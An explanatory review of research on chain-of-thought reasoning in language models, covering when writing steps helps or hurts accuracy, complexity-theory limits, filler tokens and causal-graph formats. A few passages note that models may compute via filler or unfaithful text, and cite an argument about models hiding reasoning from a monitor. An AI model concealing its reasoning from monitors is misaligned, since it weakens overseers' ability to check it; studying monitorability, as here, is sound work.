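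### Does "think step by step" still help?

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step does little, because it already does so. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that the instruction brought reasoning models only marginal benefits and made them take 20% to 80% longer to respond. Other models improved modestly on average, especially those that do not write out steps by default, but their answers also became more variable.

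The steps may still matter for reasoning models, because the study compared writing steps with writing slightly more of them. Measuring what the steps contribute requires a comparison with the steps turned off.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested how well models predict which research ideas will succeed. Qwen3 gained about 5 points from its thinking mode, and GPT-5 improved as its thinking budget rose from low to high, though by less each time. Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, saw its score fall from 30.02% to 27.38% when a prompt asked it to reason first, but on a second set of questions, reasoning first raised its score from 12.80% to 36.29%.

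### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Describing a face, for example, may make it harder to recognise later. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks on which psychologists had found such effects and gave versions of them to language models. Writing out steps consistently made the models do worse on three of the six.

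In the first, each model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered directly and 64.4% when it wrote out steps, and Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score barely changed.

The second task was to recognize a previously seen face among five images. All six models did worse when they wrote out steps, though for one the difference could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 44.0% to 29.6%.

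In the third and most informative task, models had to learn labels for ten vehicles, going through the list repeatedly and getting feedback after every guess. One feature of the vehicles matched the label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average to get the whole list right when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it wrote out steps. With steps, it often had not succeeded when the test stopped after 15 passes. It got stuck at about eight vehicles out of ten, the score it would get by relying on the 80% feature. Steps no longer hurt when the researchers told the model to match licence plates, so the harm came from the rule the model wrote down rather than from writing out steps.

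Results on the other three tasks were mixed. Explaining makes people worse at spotting contradictory statements, but on one dataset for this task, writing out steps raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where writing out steps might do harm, so we can't infer from their results how often it does harm in ordinary use.

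More reasoning can also make answers less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, told models that they had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant riddle about the probability that these were particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, and to about 80% when the distraction was Python code. The reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distraction.

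OpenAI's o3, however, was fairly stable on the riddles, and with the Python code it generally did better with more reasoning. Longer reasoning also didn't hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways, and the difference matters. In one setup, they asked for a set amount of reasoning, starting from none. In the other, they let the model decide how much to write, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. A commenter on *Inverse Scaling in Test Time Compute*, a LessWrong forum post about the paper, points out that a confused model may both write more and answer wrongly, in which case the length doesn't cause the error.

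The objection is strongest for the second setup, where the model alone determined the length of its reasoning. DeepSeek R1's drop from 70% to 30% with five riddles occurred only in that setup. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both, and confusion can't explain its drop in the first setup because the researchers chose how much reasoning to request before the model saw the question.

### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

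Writing out steps does not always help more recent models, even on symbolic tasks, where it might be expected to. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual letters. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. The models already had nearly perfect scores on several of these tasks, so writing out steps could raise those scores only slightly and could also lower them.

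Results on commonsense questions are mixed. *BrainBench* (2026) found that thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, where the literal reading is wrong, but hurt on some questions about everyday physics and the scope of words. The paper suggests that the model's first intuition was sometimes correct on these, and that long deliberation gave it chances to abandon that intuition.

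*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) looked at questions about what other people believe or intend. Longer reasoning was correlated with wrong answers, and limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem. The effect of the limit is better evidence than the correlation, for the reason the LessWrong comment gives. A moderate amount of reasoning worked best, which agrees with a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), that describes accuracy as usually rising as the chain gets longer, then falling.

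With an inverted U, a very long chain can do worse than a shorter one and still beat a direct answer. Gema and colleagues found that all the models they tested struggled with long reasoning on logic puzzles with dozens of clues, but few people would expect a model to solve such a puzzle without writing out steps. These newer studies also don't repeat the earlier tests, so current models might no longer fail the ones about vehicles or fruit, even though they lose accuracy on other tasks.

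### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should use the same model with and without steps. Liu and colleagues' most striking result, a drop of 36.3 points, instead compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, which reasons before every answer. They could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning, and the two models differ in other ways. GPT-4o scored 23.1 points lower when it wrote out steps than when it answered directly.

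*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) shows that comparing different models can misleadingly suggest that reasoning does harm. The paper measured a conversational quality it calls warm restraint, and separately trained reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than chat models. It also tested 11 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, three models did significantly better, none did significantly worse, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

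A fair comparison also needs a direct baseline that doesn't write out steps. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled in a reasoning model's thinking section with one sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so the model went straight to its solution. With a limit of 700 tokens, this approach, called NoThinking, scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems, compared with 28.9% for normal thinking. But the solution could itself contain worked steps, so the experiment compares a short chain of reasoning with a long one. On one programming benchmark, NoThinking used almost as many tokens as normal thinking.

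Models also do not always follow an instruction to skip thinking, and some resume it without any visible marker, according to another survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Sprague and colleagues guarded against this by recording where in each response the answer appeared. The comparison means little if a supposedly direct answer comes after 200 words of working.

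The token budget can decide the result. When a response reached Ma and colleagues' limit, their software forced the model to give a final answer. At 700 tokens, this cut off many chains of thought before they had made much progress. At around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking was more accurate on a single attempt than skipping it. Without a limit, normal thinking also did better on most benchmarks other than theorem proving, but used two to five times as many tokens.

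One reasonable way to handle this is to let each method write as much as it needs and report how much computation it used, which shows whether steps help at all. Another, which Sprague and colleagues recommend, is to give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by letting the direct method answer many times and combining its answers. This shows whether steps are the best use of that computation.

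NoThinking looked best on a score called pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c out of n attempts at a problem are correct, then:

```
pass@k = 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k)

n = 10, c = 3, k = 2:   1 - 21/45 = 0.53
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. In the example, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time, while a pair contains at least one correct answer 53% of the time. Sampling several attempts is valuable when software can check the answers, as with formal proofs. Otherwise someone still has to work out which attempt is right, so pass@k overstates how useful the method is.

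Comparing the two methods can also be misleading if one fails to give an answer more often. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, choosing the best of four apartments, Llama 3.1 70B scored 42% on the hardest questions when it answered directly and 6% when it wrote out steps. It often gave no answer after writing out the steps, so most of the drop probably doesn't reflect how well it judged the apartments.

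The same problem can make writing out steps look more helpful than it is. On the second test set in the forecasting study, Qwen3 scored 2.69% when answering directly and 20.06% with reasoning, a gap of about 17 points. If the task was to choose between two ideas, random guessing would score about 50%, so both scores probably reflect trouble with the answer format or a strict scoring rule. After the researchers trained Qwen3 to answer directly, it scored 63.43%. Their best version with reasoning scored about 4 points higher, at 67.49%, but two other versions with reasoning scored lower than the direct one.

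*Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3.1 8B preferred certain answer letters on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, whatever the question, and that writing out steps made this worse. With steps, the model chose C almost every time and never chose D. The researchers cut off each chain of steps at 100 tokens, so some chains may have ended before the model could correct the preference.

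Finally, the two prompts should differ only in whether they ask for steps. If the step-by-step prompt also includes advice, examples or a clearer description of the answer format, any of these could cause the gain. UtilityBench avoids this problem by giving the same hint about refusing in both modes and changing only the thinking setting.

### Results by type of task

| Task | Effect of writing steps | Evidence |
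|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, symbol manipulation, logic | 7 to 14 points better on average | Sprague and colleagues, 2024 |
| Commonsense, reading and most other tasks | 0.7 points better on average | Sprague and colleagues, 2024 |
| Actuarial questions | about 3.5 points better on average; from 2 worse to 13 better | *ActuBench*, April 2026 |
| Astronomical classification | 7 to 12 points better for three of five model families | *AstroAlertBench*, May 2026 |
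| Forecasting research success | about 5 points better for Qwen3; mixed for Llama 3.1 | *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, May 2026 |
| Predicting survey answers | within 2 points either way | *Synthetic Personalities*, June 2026 |
| Deciding whether to answer or refuse | better on answerable questions, worse where refusing is right | *UtilityBench*, October 2026 |
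| Recognising palindromes | worse for Qwen3.6-27B, almost no change for Gemma4-31B | *SyntaxBench*, October 2026 |
| Counting with distractions | 10 to 20 points worse for Claude Opus 4 with long reasoning; o3 mostly stable or better | Gema and colleagues, 2025 |
| Strings with hidden rules | up to 23 points worse; little change for one model | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
| Recognising faces | 2 to 14 points worse | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |
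| Learning labels with exceptions | 2.3 to 4.3 times as many passes needed | Liu and colleagues, 2024 |

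## Why would writing steps down help a model that could answer at once?

Writing steps can help a model even though it adds no new facts about the question. The best-understood reason is that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before each token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. Steps can also connect facts that rarely appeared together in the training data. But some models also improve when they produce rows of dots, or after training on steps from a different problem, so part of the benefit can be unrelated to what the steps mean. Readers therefore can't be sure the answer came from the steps unless the model needed them to reach it.

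### Ten lookups in a row

Take a table that sends each digit to another digit:

```
digit:     0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
leads to:  4  7  9  8  2  0  1  5  6  0
```

Start at 3 and follow the table ten times. A model that writes down every value produces this:

```
3 → 8 → 6 → 1 → 7 → 5 → 0 → 4 → 2 → 9 → 0
```

Each new value takes one lookup. The model finds the last value it wrote, looks it up and writes the next one.

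Answering at once is harder because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must compute a direct answer in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. Every token goes through this stack, and at each layer the model can use what the layer below computed for that token and all earlier ones. Results move only up the stack, except that the token the model writes enters at the bottom on the next run. If one lookup takes one layer, ten successive lookups take ten layers.

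There is a faster way. The model could work out where every digit leads after two lookups, doing all ten digits at the same time, then combine those results to get four lookups, and then eight:

```
after 2 lookups:   3 → 6
after 4 lookups:   3 → 7
after 8 lookups:   3 → 2
2 more lookups:    2 → 0
```

This takes four rounds instead of ten, which might well fit inside a model with dozens of layers. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of lookups, while the number of layers stays the same. This small table also allows an even easier shortcut, because the values repeat once 0 has come up. That shortcut would not work if every lookup used a different table.

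### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input. Five classes matter here:

- AC⁰ contains problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, however long the input. Such circuits can be very wide, but they can't even tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones.
- TC⁰ also allows gates that take a majority vote. It covers work that many processors could do side by side in a few rounds.
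- L contains problems that need very little memory, growing only with the logarithm of the input length.
- P contains problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a polynomial of the input length.
- P/poly contains problems for circuits of polynomial size and any depth, with a separate circuit allowed for each input length.

Earlier work had placed transformers that answer at once inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this limit changes with the number of written steps. They assumed that the model's internal numbers become slightly more precise as the input gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed fixed precision with rounding after every operation, which is closer to real hardware.

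| Steps written for an input of length n | Precision grows with n | Precision is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | within TC⁰ | within AC⁰ |
| About log n | within L | within AC⁰ |
| About n | at least every regular language | at least every regular language |
| Polynomial in n | exactly P | exactly P/poly |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one pass through the input. Tracking a position through a series of moves is one such task. A few steps add little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name any concrete problem for which a logarithmic number would help. A number of steps proportional to n² is enough to find out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links.

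The proof for fixed precision shows why the steps have to contain results. Li and colleagues take any circuit with T gates and build a transformer that simulates it in T steps. At each step the transformer looks up the two inputs of one gate, computes the gate's output and writes it down. The written value then enters at the bottom layer, so the gate's depth in the circuit no longer matters.

Both sets of results depend on assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step, although their upper limits hold without these. Li and colleagues allow the model's weights to differ with input length. With growing precision, the claim that steps add power also relies on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than P. With fixed precision, the claim needs no conjecture, because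 mathematicians have proved that AC⁰ is smaller than P/poly. The 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* still finds that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do on inputs of any length. They don't establish whether training would find that setting, or whether a particular model needs steps for a particular question. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on four tasks. One was a version of the lookup problem in which each table shuffles five numbers and every step uses a new table. The models solved this task when they wrote out steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing.

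Models trained on steps also get more information during training, which could explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same intermediate results but didn't let them read those results back before answering. On the three tasks thought to be inherently serial, these models always did worse than models that wrote the steps, and the difference was largest for models with few layers. The fourth task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, can be done in parallel, and shallow models handled reasonably long inputs without steps.

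If steps help by storing results, most of the prose around those results should be unnecessary. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect on accuracy. Replacing each written number with a single special token improved multiplication of five-digit numbers, but this method did worse on problems where a token had to store larger numbers. Steps help most with mathematics and logic, which also fits the serial computation explanation.

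### Joining facts that rarely appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) suggest in *Why think step by step?* that written steps help a model connect things that rarely appear together in its training text. This explanation doesn't depend on the number of layers. A model learns the relation between two things well if they often appear in the same text. In their example, a model is asked about the climate of France's capital. Pages about France name Paris and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages connect France directly to an oceanic climate. Writing "the capital of France is Paris" first lets the model use two relations it has learned well.

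In probabilities, suppose a model knows A and has to predict C, and B is the only link between them. Then:

```
P(C | A) = sum over all values of B of  P(C | B) × P(B | A)
```

Suppose a model has read nothing about glasses falling on yoga mats. It has learned that a yoga mat gives a soft landing 90% of the time, and that a glass breaks in 10% of soft landings and 80% of hard ones. If it first considers how the glass lands, it can estimate the chance of breaking as 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17. If it guessed directly, it would have little to go on except how often falling glasses break in general. The landing is like the mediator node in an influence graph, so a graph could help a model in this way even when there is nothing to calculate.

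Prystawski and colleagues proved a simple version of this for variables that form a chain, where the model sees only neighbouring pairs in training. The proof sets no limit on how much the model can compute. The training objective also pulls the model towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables it never saw together, nothing else shapes its direct estimate, which is 0.5 if there are two possible values. Estimating through the variables in between gives a weighted average of the true probability and 0.5. If the true probability is 0.9 and has 80% of the weight, the estimate is 0.82.

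Researchers generated networks of 100 two-valued variables and trained small language models from scratch on samples from them. Each sample showed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and some pairs never appeared together. The models estimated probabilities for these pairs better when they first generated values for other variables, whether the researchers or the model chose those variables. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, which counts against an explanation based on extra computation alone. Generating other variables first also had no real benefit when the training samples showed nearly all the variables at once, or when the clusters didn't match the true connections.

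Steps were unnecessary for pairs that had often appeared together, because direct estimates for those pairs were almost perfect. This may be one reason steps add little on most commonsense questions but help on StrategyQA, whose questions combine separate facts.

In the experiment, the researchers averaged each estimate over ten generated chains, whereas a chatbot usually writes only one. With few chains, the error was high because the chains varied so much. The benefit should therefore be clearest when each link is nearly certain, as with France and Paris, and weaker when each step is a guess.

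Models can also sometimes combine facts that never appeared together in training, without writing out steps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments on models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, trained on invented facts. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A newly invented fact can't have appeared beside a real one in the original training data, so the separation of facts there doesn't fully explain when a model needs to write steps.

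### Rows of dots

The extra tokens might also help simply because the model does some computation at each one. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the steps with dots, known as filler tokens. Their main task was to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero, adding each column separately and dropping the carries:

```
list:       01  10  73  27
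pair sums:  11  74  28  83  37  90
```

Here 73 and 27 give 90, and adding 10 gives 00, so the answer is yes. A model can do this work in parallel because no dot needs another's result. Each dot can add one pair in one layer and check for a matching third entry in the next. The answer is yes if any dot finds a match.

A small four-layer transformer answered every question about 12-entry lists correctly when it was given filler dots. Without the dots it scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. On six-entry lists it learned the task with or without them. In a second task, the information needed to interpret a list came only after the list. Accuracy was 78.7% without extra tokens, 93.6% with filler dots and 95.1% with written steps.

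The models learned to use the dots only with the right training, in which half of the examples spelled out the pair sums. When the researchers trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed around 71%, no better than without dots. Training on written steps that depended on one another didn't help either, because dots can't reproduce that kind of work. Large models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks.

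Dots let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. In the lookup problem, the model could use each of ten dots to compute where one digit leads after two lookups, then combine the results in the next layer. But it can't use the dots to bring a finished result back to the bottom layer, because every dot is the same token. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that fixed precision lowers this to AC⁰. Filler therefore cannot replace written steps on long serial problems, unless the widely believed conjectures are wrong.

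### Filler in newer models

Some newer models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) added dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. The worked examples in the prompt contained filler too.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
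| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

With its normal reasoning suppressed, Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also improved on the equations, from 31% to 46%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model's computation on those tokens can't use the question that follows.

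The researchers then looked for the calculation inside the model. When DeepSeek V3 added two recalled numbers, they could read the first number from its internal activations at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before a correct answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

To test whether the answer relied on these activations, the researchers used activation patching. They took pairs of questions that differed only in the recalled fact and copied the activations at the dots from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the question that supplied the activations rose from about 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The activations at the dots therefore influenced the answer, though the model could evidently use other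 information too.

In the equations task, the values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered directly. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that the dots spread out the model's usual single pass rather than work like a hidden chain of thought.

Other models respond less consistently. In Brauer and colleagues' own tests, a 480-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model improved only slightly on one task and not at all on addition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 types of filler on four-digit multiplication with a smaller Qwen3 model. The types that hurt most when the prompt had no worked examples helped most when it had five or ten. With Qwen3.5-397B, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits lowered it from about 90% to almost zero. The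 choice of filler shouldn't make nearly this much difference if only the amount of computation mattered, so some filler apparently changes what kind of output the model produces.

### Steps that don't fit the problem

Steps could also work as a cue. Worked examples in a prompt may lead a model to produce a careful solution even if the examples are poor. Li and colleagues mention two papers from 2022 in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning still helped, and take this to suggest that the form of the steps matters at least as much as their content. But those results concern the examples in the prompt, and the model may still write correct steps of its own and rely on them.

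In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) changed the steps that models learned from. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the path. The record had a line for every cell the algorithm considered or finished with, so software could check every step a model wrote, which is rarely possible with prose.

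Models trained on correct records beat models trained on paths alone, but often gave a correct path after an invalid record. The researchers then swapped records between mazes, so each record described a search through the wrong maze. Models trained on the swapped records did about as well as models trained on correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths made the models more accurate without making their records more valid.

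A model can't learn to store partial results for the current maze from a record of a different one. The benefit probably comes from computation done while the model writes, as with filler, or from some effect on training. It is less clear how far this applies to other tasks. The answer here is a long list of moves, so even a model with no search record works through the maze one step at a time, rather than having to give the result of ten lookups in a single token. Large language models also start from human text, in which the steps of a solution usually belong to the problem being solved.

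### When must the answer pass through the text?

These explanations are compatible, and more than one may apply to the same answer. They do lead to different predictions about what happens if someone interferes with the steps:

| Source of the benefit | Dots replace the steps | Someone changes a written result |
|---|---|---|
| Serial computation | the benefit disappears | the answer changes |
| Joining separate facts | the benefit disappears | the answer changes |
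| Extra parallel computation | the benefit remains | the answer stays the same |
| Cueing | depends on whether the dots give the same cue | the answer may stay the same |

Suppose a model can't do more than a few lookups in one pass. Its final 0 must then come from a value it wrote late in the chain, so if someone changes the ninth value from 9 to 1, the model should answer 7. A model that can't reach the answer without its written results has to use them. Brauer and colleagues cite a related argument by Emmons and colleagues, that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor on tasks where they need a chain of thought.

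Whether a model needs written steps has to be shown for each model and task. A model that must write down values to do a hundred lookups may be able to do three silently, so the values it writes for those three could be irrelevant to its answer. Testing the model without steps helps, but may underestimate what it can do silently. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the equations directly and 61% with filler, so a direct test alone would have made written steps look necessary for many questions that didn't require them. More training can also make steps unnecessary. In the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues, models no longer needed them for pairs of variables that had often appeared together in training.

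When the benefit comes from computation or cueing, the text may be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer. Dots look empty, but Pfau and colleagues point out that ordinary sentences could serve the same purpose, and a reader might take those for the actual reasoning. Such computation can sometimes be inspected. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from activations at the filler tokens in 82% to 94% of cases, with a language model choosing among the candidates. But they needed access to the model's internals, and they chose tasks with clear intermediate values.

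Even when a model needs the written tokens, they may not mean what they appear to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that they are best understood as stored state that lets a computation continue from one token to the next, and that reading them as English can mislead. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces the readable chain of thought with trained abstract tokens. A model may not even need tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer that runs its layers repeatedly can do any deterministic computation a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. The argument that written steps are necessary therefore applies to today's usual design, in which text is the only way back to the bottom layer, but not to language models in general.

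Nor does necessity guarantee completeness: a model might depend on all ten written lookups and still not mention what made it choose that table.

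## Does a graph or other fixed format help more than free prose?

A graph or other fixed format can help more than free prose, mainly when the model can fill it in correctly and then read the answer off it. The most detailed evidence comes from *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), in which models wrote down a causal graph before judging a causal claim. This raised the main model's F1 from 77.5 to 86.5 out of 100, while writing a separate prose analysis first made the model do worse. A similar method failed badly on questions about family relationships. Most other studies of fixed formats report smaller or less consistent gains, and a format can lower accuracy if it leaves the model less room to reason.

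### When several causal graphs fit the facts

The questions in the main experiment come from Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which each question lists the correlations and independences among some variables, then makes a claim about causes. Suppose that A, B and C all correlate with one another, but A and C are independent given B. This means that anyone who already knows B learns nothing more about C from A. Three causal graphs fit these facts:

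```
A → B → C     A causes B
A ← B ← C     B causes A
A ← B → C     B causes A
```

The answer is yes only if the claim holds in every graph that fits the facts. "A causes B" is true in only one of those graphs, so the correct answer is no.

Sometimes the facts do settle the direction of the arrows. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but both can set off an alarm. Once the alarm has rung, ruling out a burglar makes an earthquake more likely. Similarly, if A and C are independent but become dependent once B is known, only A → B ← C fits, so "A causes B" follows. B is called a collider because two arrows point into it.

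A summary graph covers all the fitting graphs at once. Its technical name is a completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG. It has an arrow where every fitting graph agrees on the direction, and a plain line where they disagree:

```
first case:    A — B — C
second case:   A → B ← C
```

The directions of some arrows follow from those of others. Suppose the second case also has a variable D that connects only to B, and that A and D are independent given B. If the arrow ran from D to B, B would be a collider between A and D, and they would not be independent given B. The arrow must therefore run from B to D.

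With five or six variables, a model has to keep track of many such inferences, and free prose has no fixed place to record them. On one five-variable question, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of prose, wrongly ruled out a connection and gave the wrong answer. When it wrote down the graph first, it answered correctly.

### Filling in the graph, then checking the claim

Sun and colleagues split the work into two turns. In the first, the model receives instructions for the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for finding the summary graph. The procedure starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes the connection between any pair that is independent, finds the colliders, and adds the arrows that follow from them. The model can reason freely at first, but must then fill in a fixed set of fields. For the first three-variable case, they would be:

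```
variables:      A, B, C
skeleton:       A-B, B-C        (connections without directions)
non-adjacent:   A-C given B
colliders:      none
directed:       none
undirected:     A-B, B-C
```

For the Qwen models, constrained decoding enforced the format by blocking any token that would break it. This ensures that the fields have the right form, but the graph can still be wrong. In the second turn, the model gets its graph back, with the original question still visible, and checks the claim against the graph. The model does all of this without extra training or an outside solver.

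The baseline model also received detailed instructions for the PC algorithm, but reasoned in prose and answered in a single turn. The experiment therefore compares a typed structure with a chain of thought, not with direct answering.

The test has 1,162 questions, and the correct answer is yes for only 180 of them, so the researchers mainly report F1. They ran Qwen3.5-27B with each method on three random seeds. The graph method raised F1 in all three runs, by 12.8, 4.0 and 10.2 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. In total, it corrected 141 of the baseline's errors and introduced 62 new ones. Recall rose from 71.7% to 86.5% and precision only from 84.4% to 86.5%, so the model improved mainly by missing fewer claims that follow from the facts. The graph method used about twice as many tokens as the baseline.

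### Was it the graph that helped?

The graph method differs from the baseline in more than the graph. It has a second turn, and its instructions use more of the vocabulary of graphs. To test the second turn, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a prose analysis in the first turn and answer in the second. These are the results from one run:

| Method | Missed "yes" answers | False "yes" answers | F1 |
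|---|---|---|---|
| Prose in one turn (baseline) | 61 | 27 | 73.0 |
| Prose analysis, then answer | 52 | 71 | 67.6 |
| Graph, then answer | 28 | 20 | 86.4 |

To test the effect of graph vocabulary, Qwen3.6-27B was given the instructions about graphs but answered in one turn without writing a graph. It scored 74.5, compared with 75.9 for its baseline and 85.7 for the full method. Neither a second turn nor graph vocabulary was enough by itself to produce the gain.

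However, the comparison with prose has a flaw, which the researchers mention among their limitations. Under the baseline's instructions, Z is a collider if X and Y both connect to Z but not to each other. This rule is wrong for the first three-variable case, where it would turn A — B — C into A → B ← C, so "A causes B" would appear to follow. The graph method's instructions include the missing condition that Z must not be among the variables that make X and Y independent.

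The two-turn prose control used the faulty rule, and its 71 false "yes" answers are the kind of error this rule would cause. The faulty rule probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Qwen3.6-27B apparently got the correct rule in its one-turn test and still did no better than its baseline. But no control combined the correct rule with a two-turn prose analysis.

The second turn of the graph version also included instructions to check every way of completing the graph and not to answer no just because a direction was unknown, while the prose version included only a request for the answer. Some of the improvement in recall could come from those instructions. The results are good evidence that the whole method works, but they probably overstate how much better a graph is than well-prompted prose.

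The format also needed good instructions. Without the PC algorithm in the prompt, the graph method scored only 36.2, about half the baseline's score. Without constrained decoding it scored 76.9, mainly because the model produced a usable graph for 74.5% of questions instead of 97.2%. The usable graphs were valid about equally often either way, so enforcing the format increased the number of usable graphs but did not improve their quality.

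Models with stronger baselines gained less. GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 85.4 to 88.6 and Gemma-4-31B's from 85.4 to 87.4. Each of these results comes from a single run, and the gain for Qwen3.5-27B varied by almost nine points between runs, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The score of the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B rose more, from 39.2 to 59.6.

The benefit also grew with the number of variables. For Qwen3.5-27B, it averaged 5.2 points with five variables and 11.9 with six. In a pilot test with seven variables, the correct answer was yes for half of the 300 questions, but the baseline answered yes only 40 times. It scored 28.4, while the graph method scored 91.9. One would expect this pattern if the graph helps by giving the model a place to keep intermediate results.

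### Does the model read the graph it wrote?

Sun and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the graph by pairing the correct summary graph for each of 192 questions with another valid graph that made a true claim false or a false claim true. For example, replacing A — B — C with A → B ← C changes the correct answer to "does A cause B?" from no to yes. They gave the model only the claim and one of the graphs, not the original facts.

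The answer changed to match the new graph in 173 of the 192 cases (90%). When the researchers only reordered the entries of the correct graph, the answer changed in 2 cases. The model clearly responded to the graph's content rather than its layout.

However, this test shows that the model can use a graph when the facts are hidden. In normal use the facts are visible, so the model could bypass the graph. When the researchers left the facts visible, only 28% of answers followed the swapped graph, compared with 3% that changed after reordering. The low rate is not necessarily a fault, because the swapped graph contradicts the facts and the model may be right to follow the facts instead.

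Two other tests indicate how much the graph contributes. Hiding the facts in the second turn but keeping the model's own graph lowered F1 from 86.4 to 82.6, so the graph contained most of what the model needed. Scrambling the graph but keeping the facts lowered F1 to 74.3, close to the baseline's 73.0. The model apparently relied on the facts to some extent when the graph was useless.

### Building errors and reading errors

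A model can fail because it builds a bad graph or because it misreads a good one. To separate these causes, Sun and colleagues took a fixed set of 128 questions and replaced the model's graphs with correct ones built by a solver, while keeping the facts visible. A missing graph counted as an error. The numbers of missing graphs below are calculated from the paper's counts of usable ones.

| Run | Errors with the model's own graph | Of these, no usable graph | Errors with the correct graph |
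|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Most errors came from building the graph, and in 27 of the 42 the model produced no usable graph. In the first and third runs, correct graphs did not change accuracy on questions where the model already had a usable one. Errors in reading the graph occurred in about 3% of answers.

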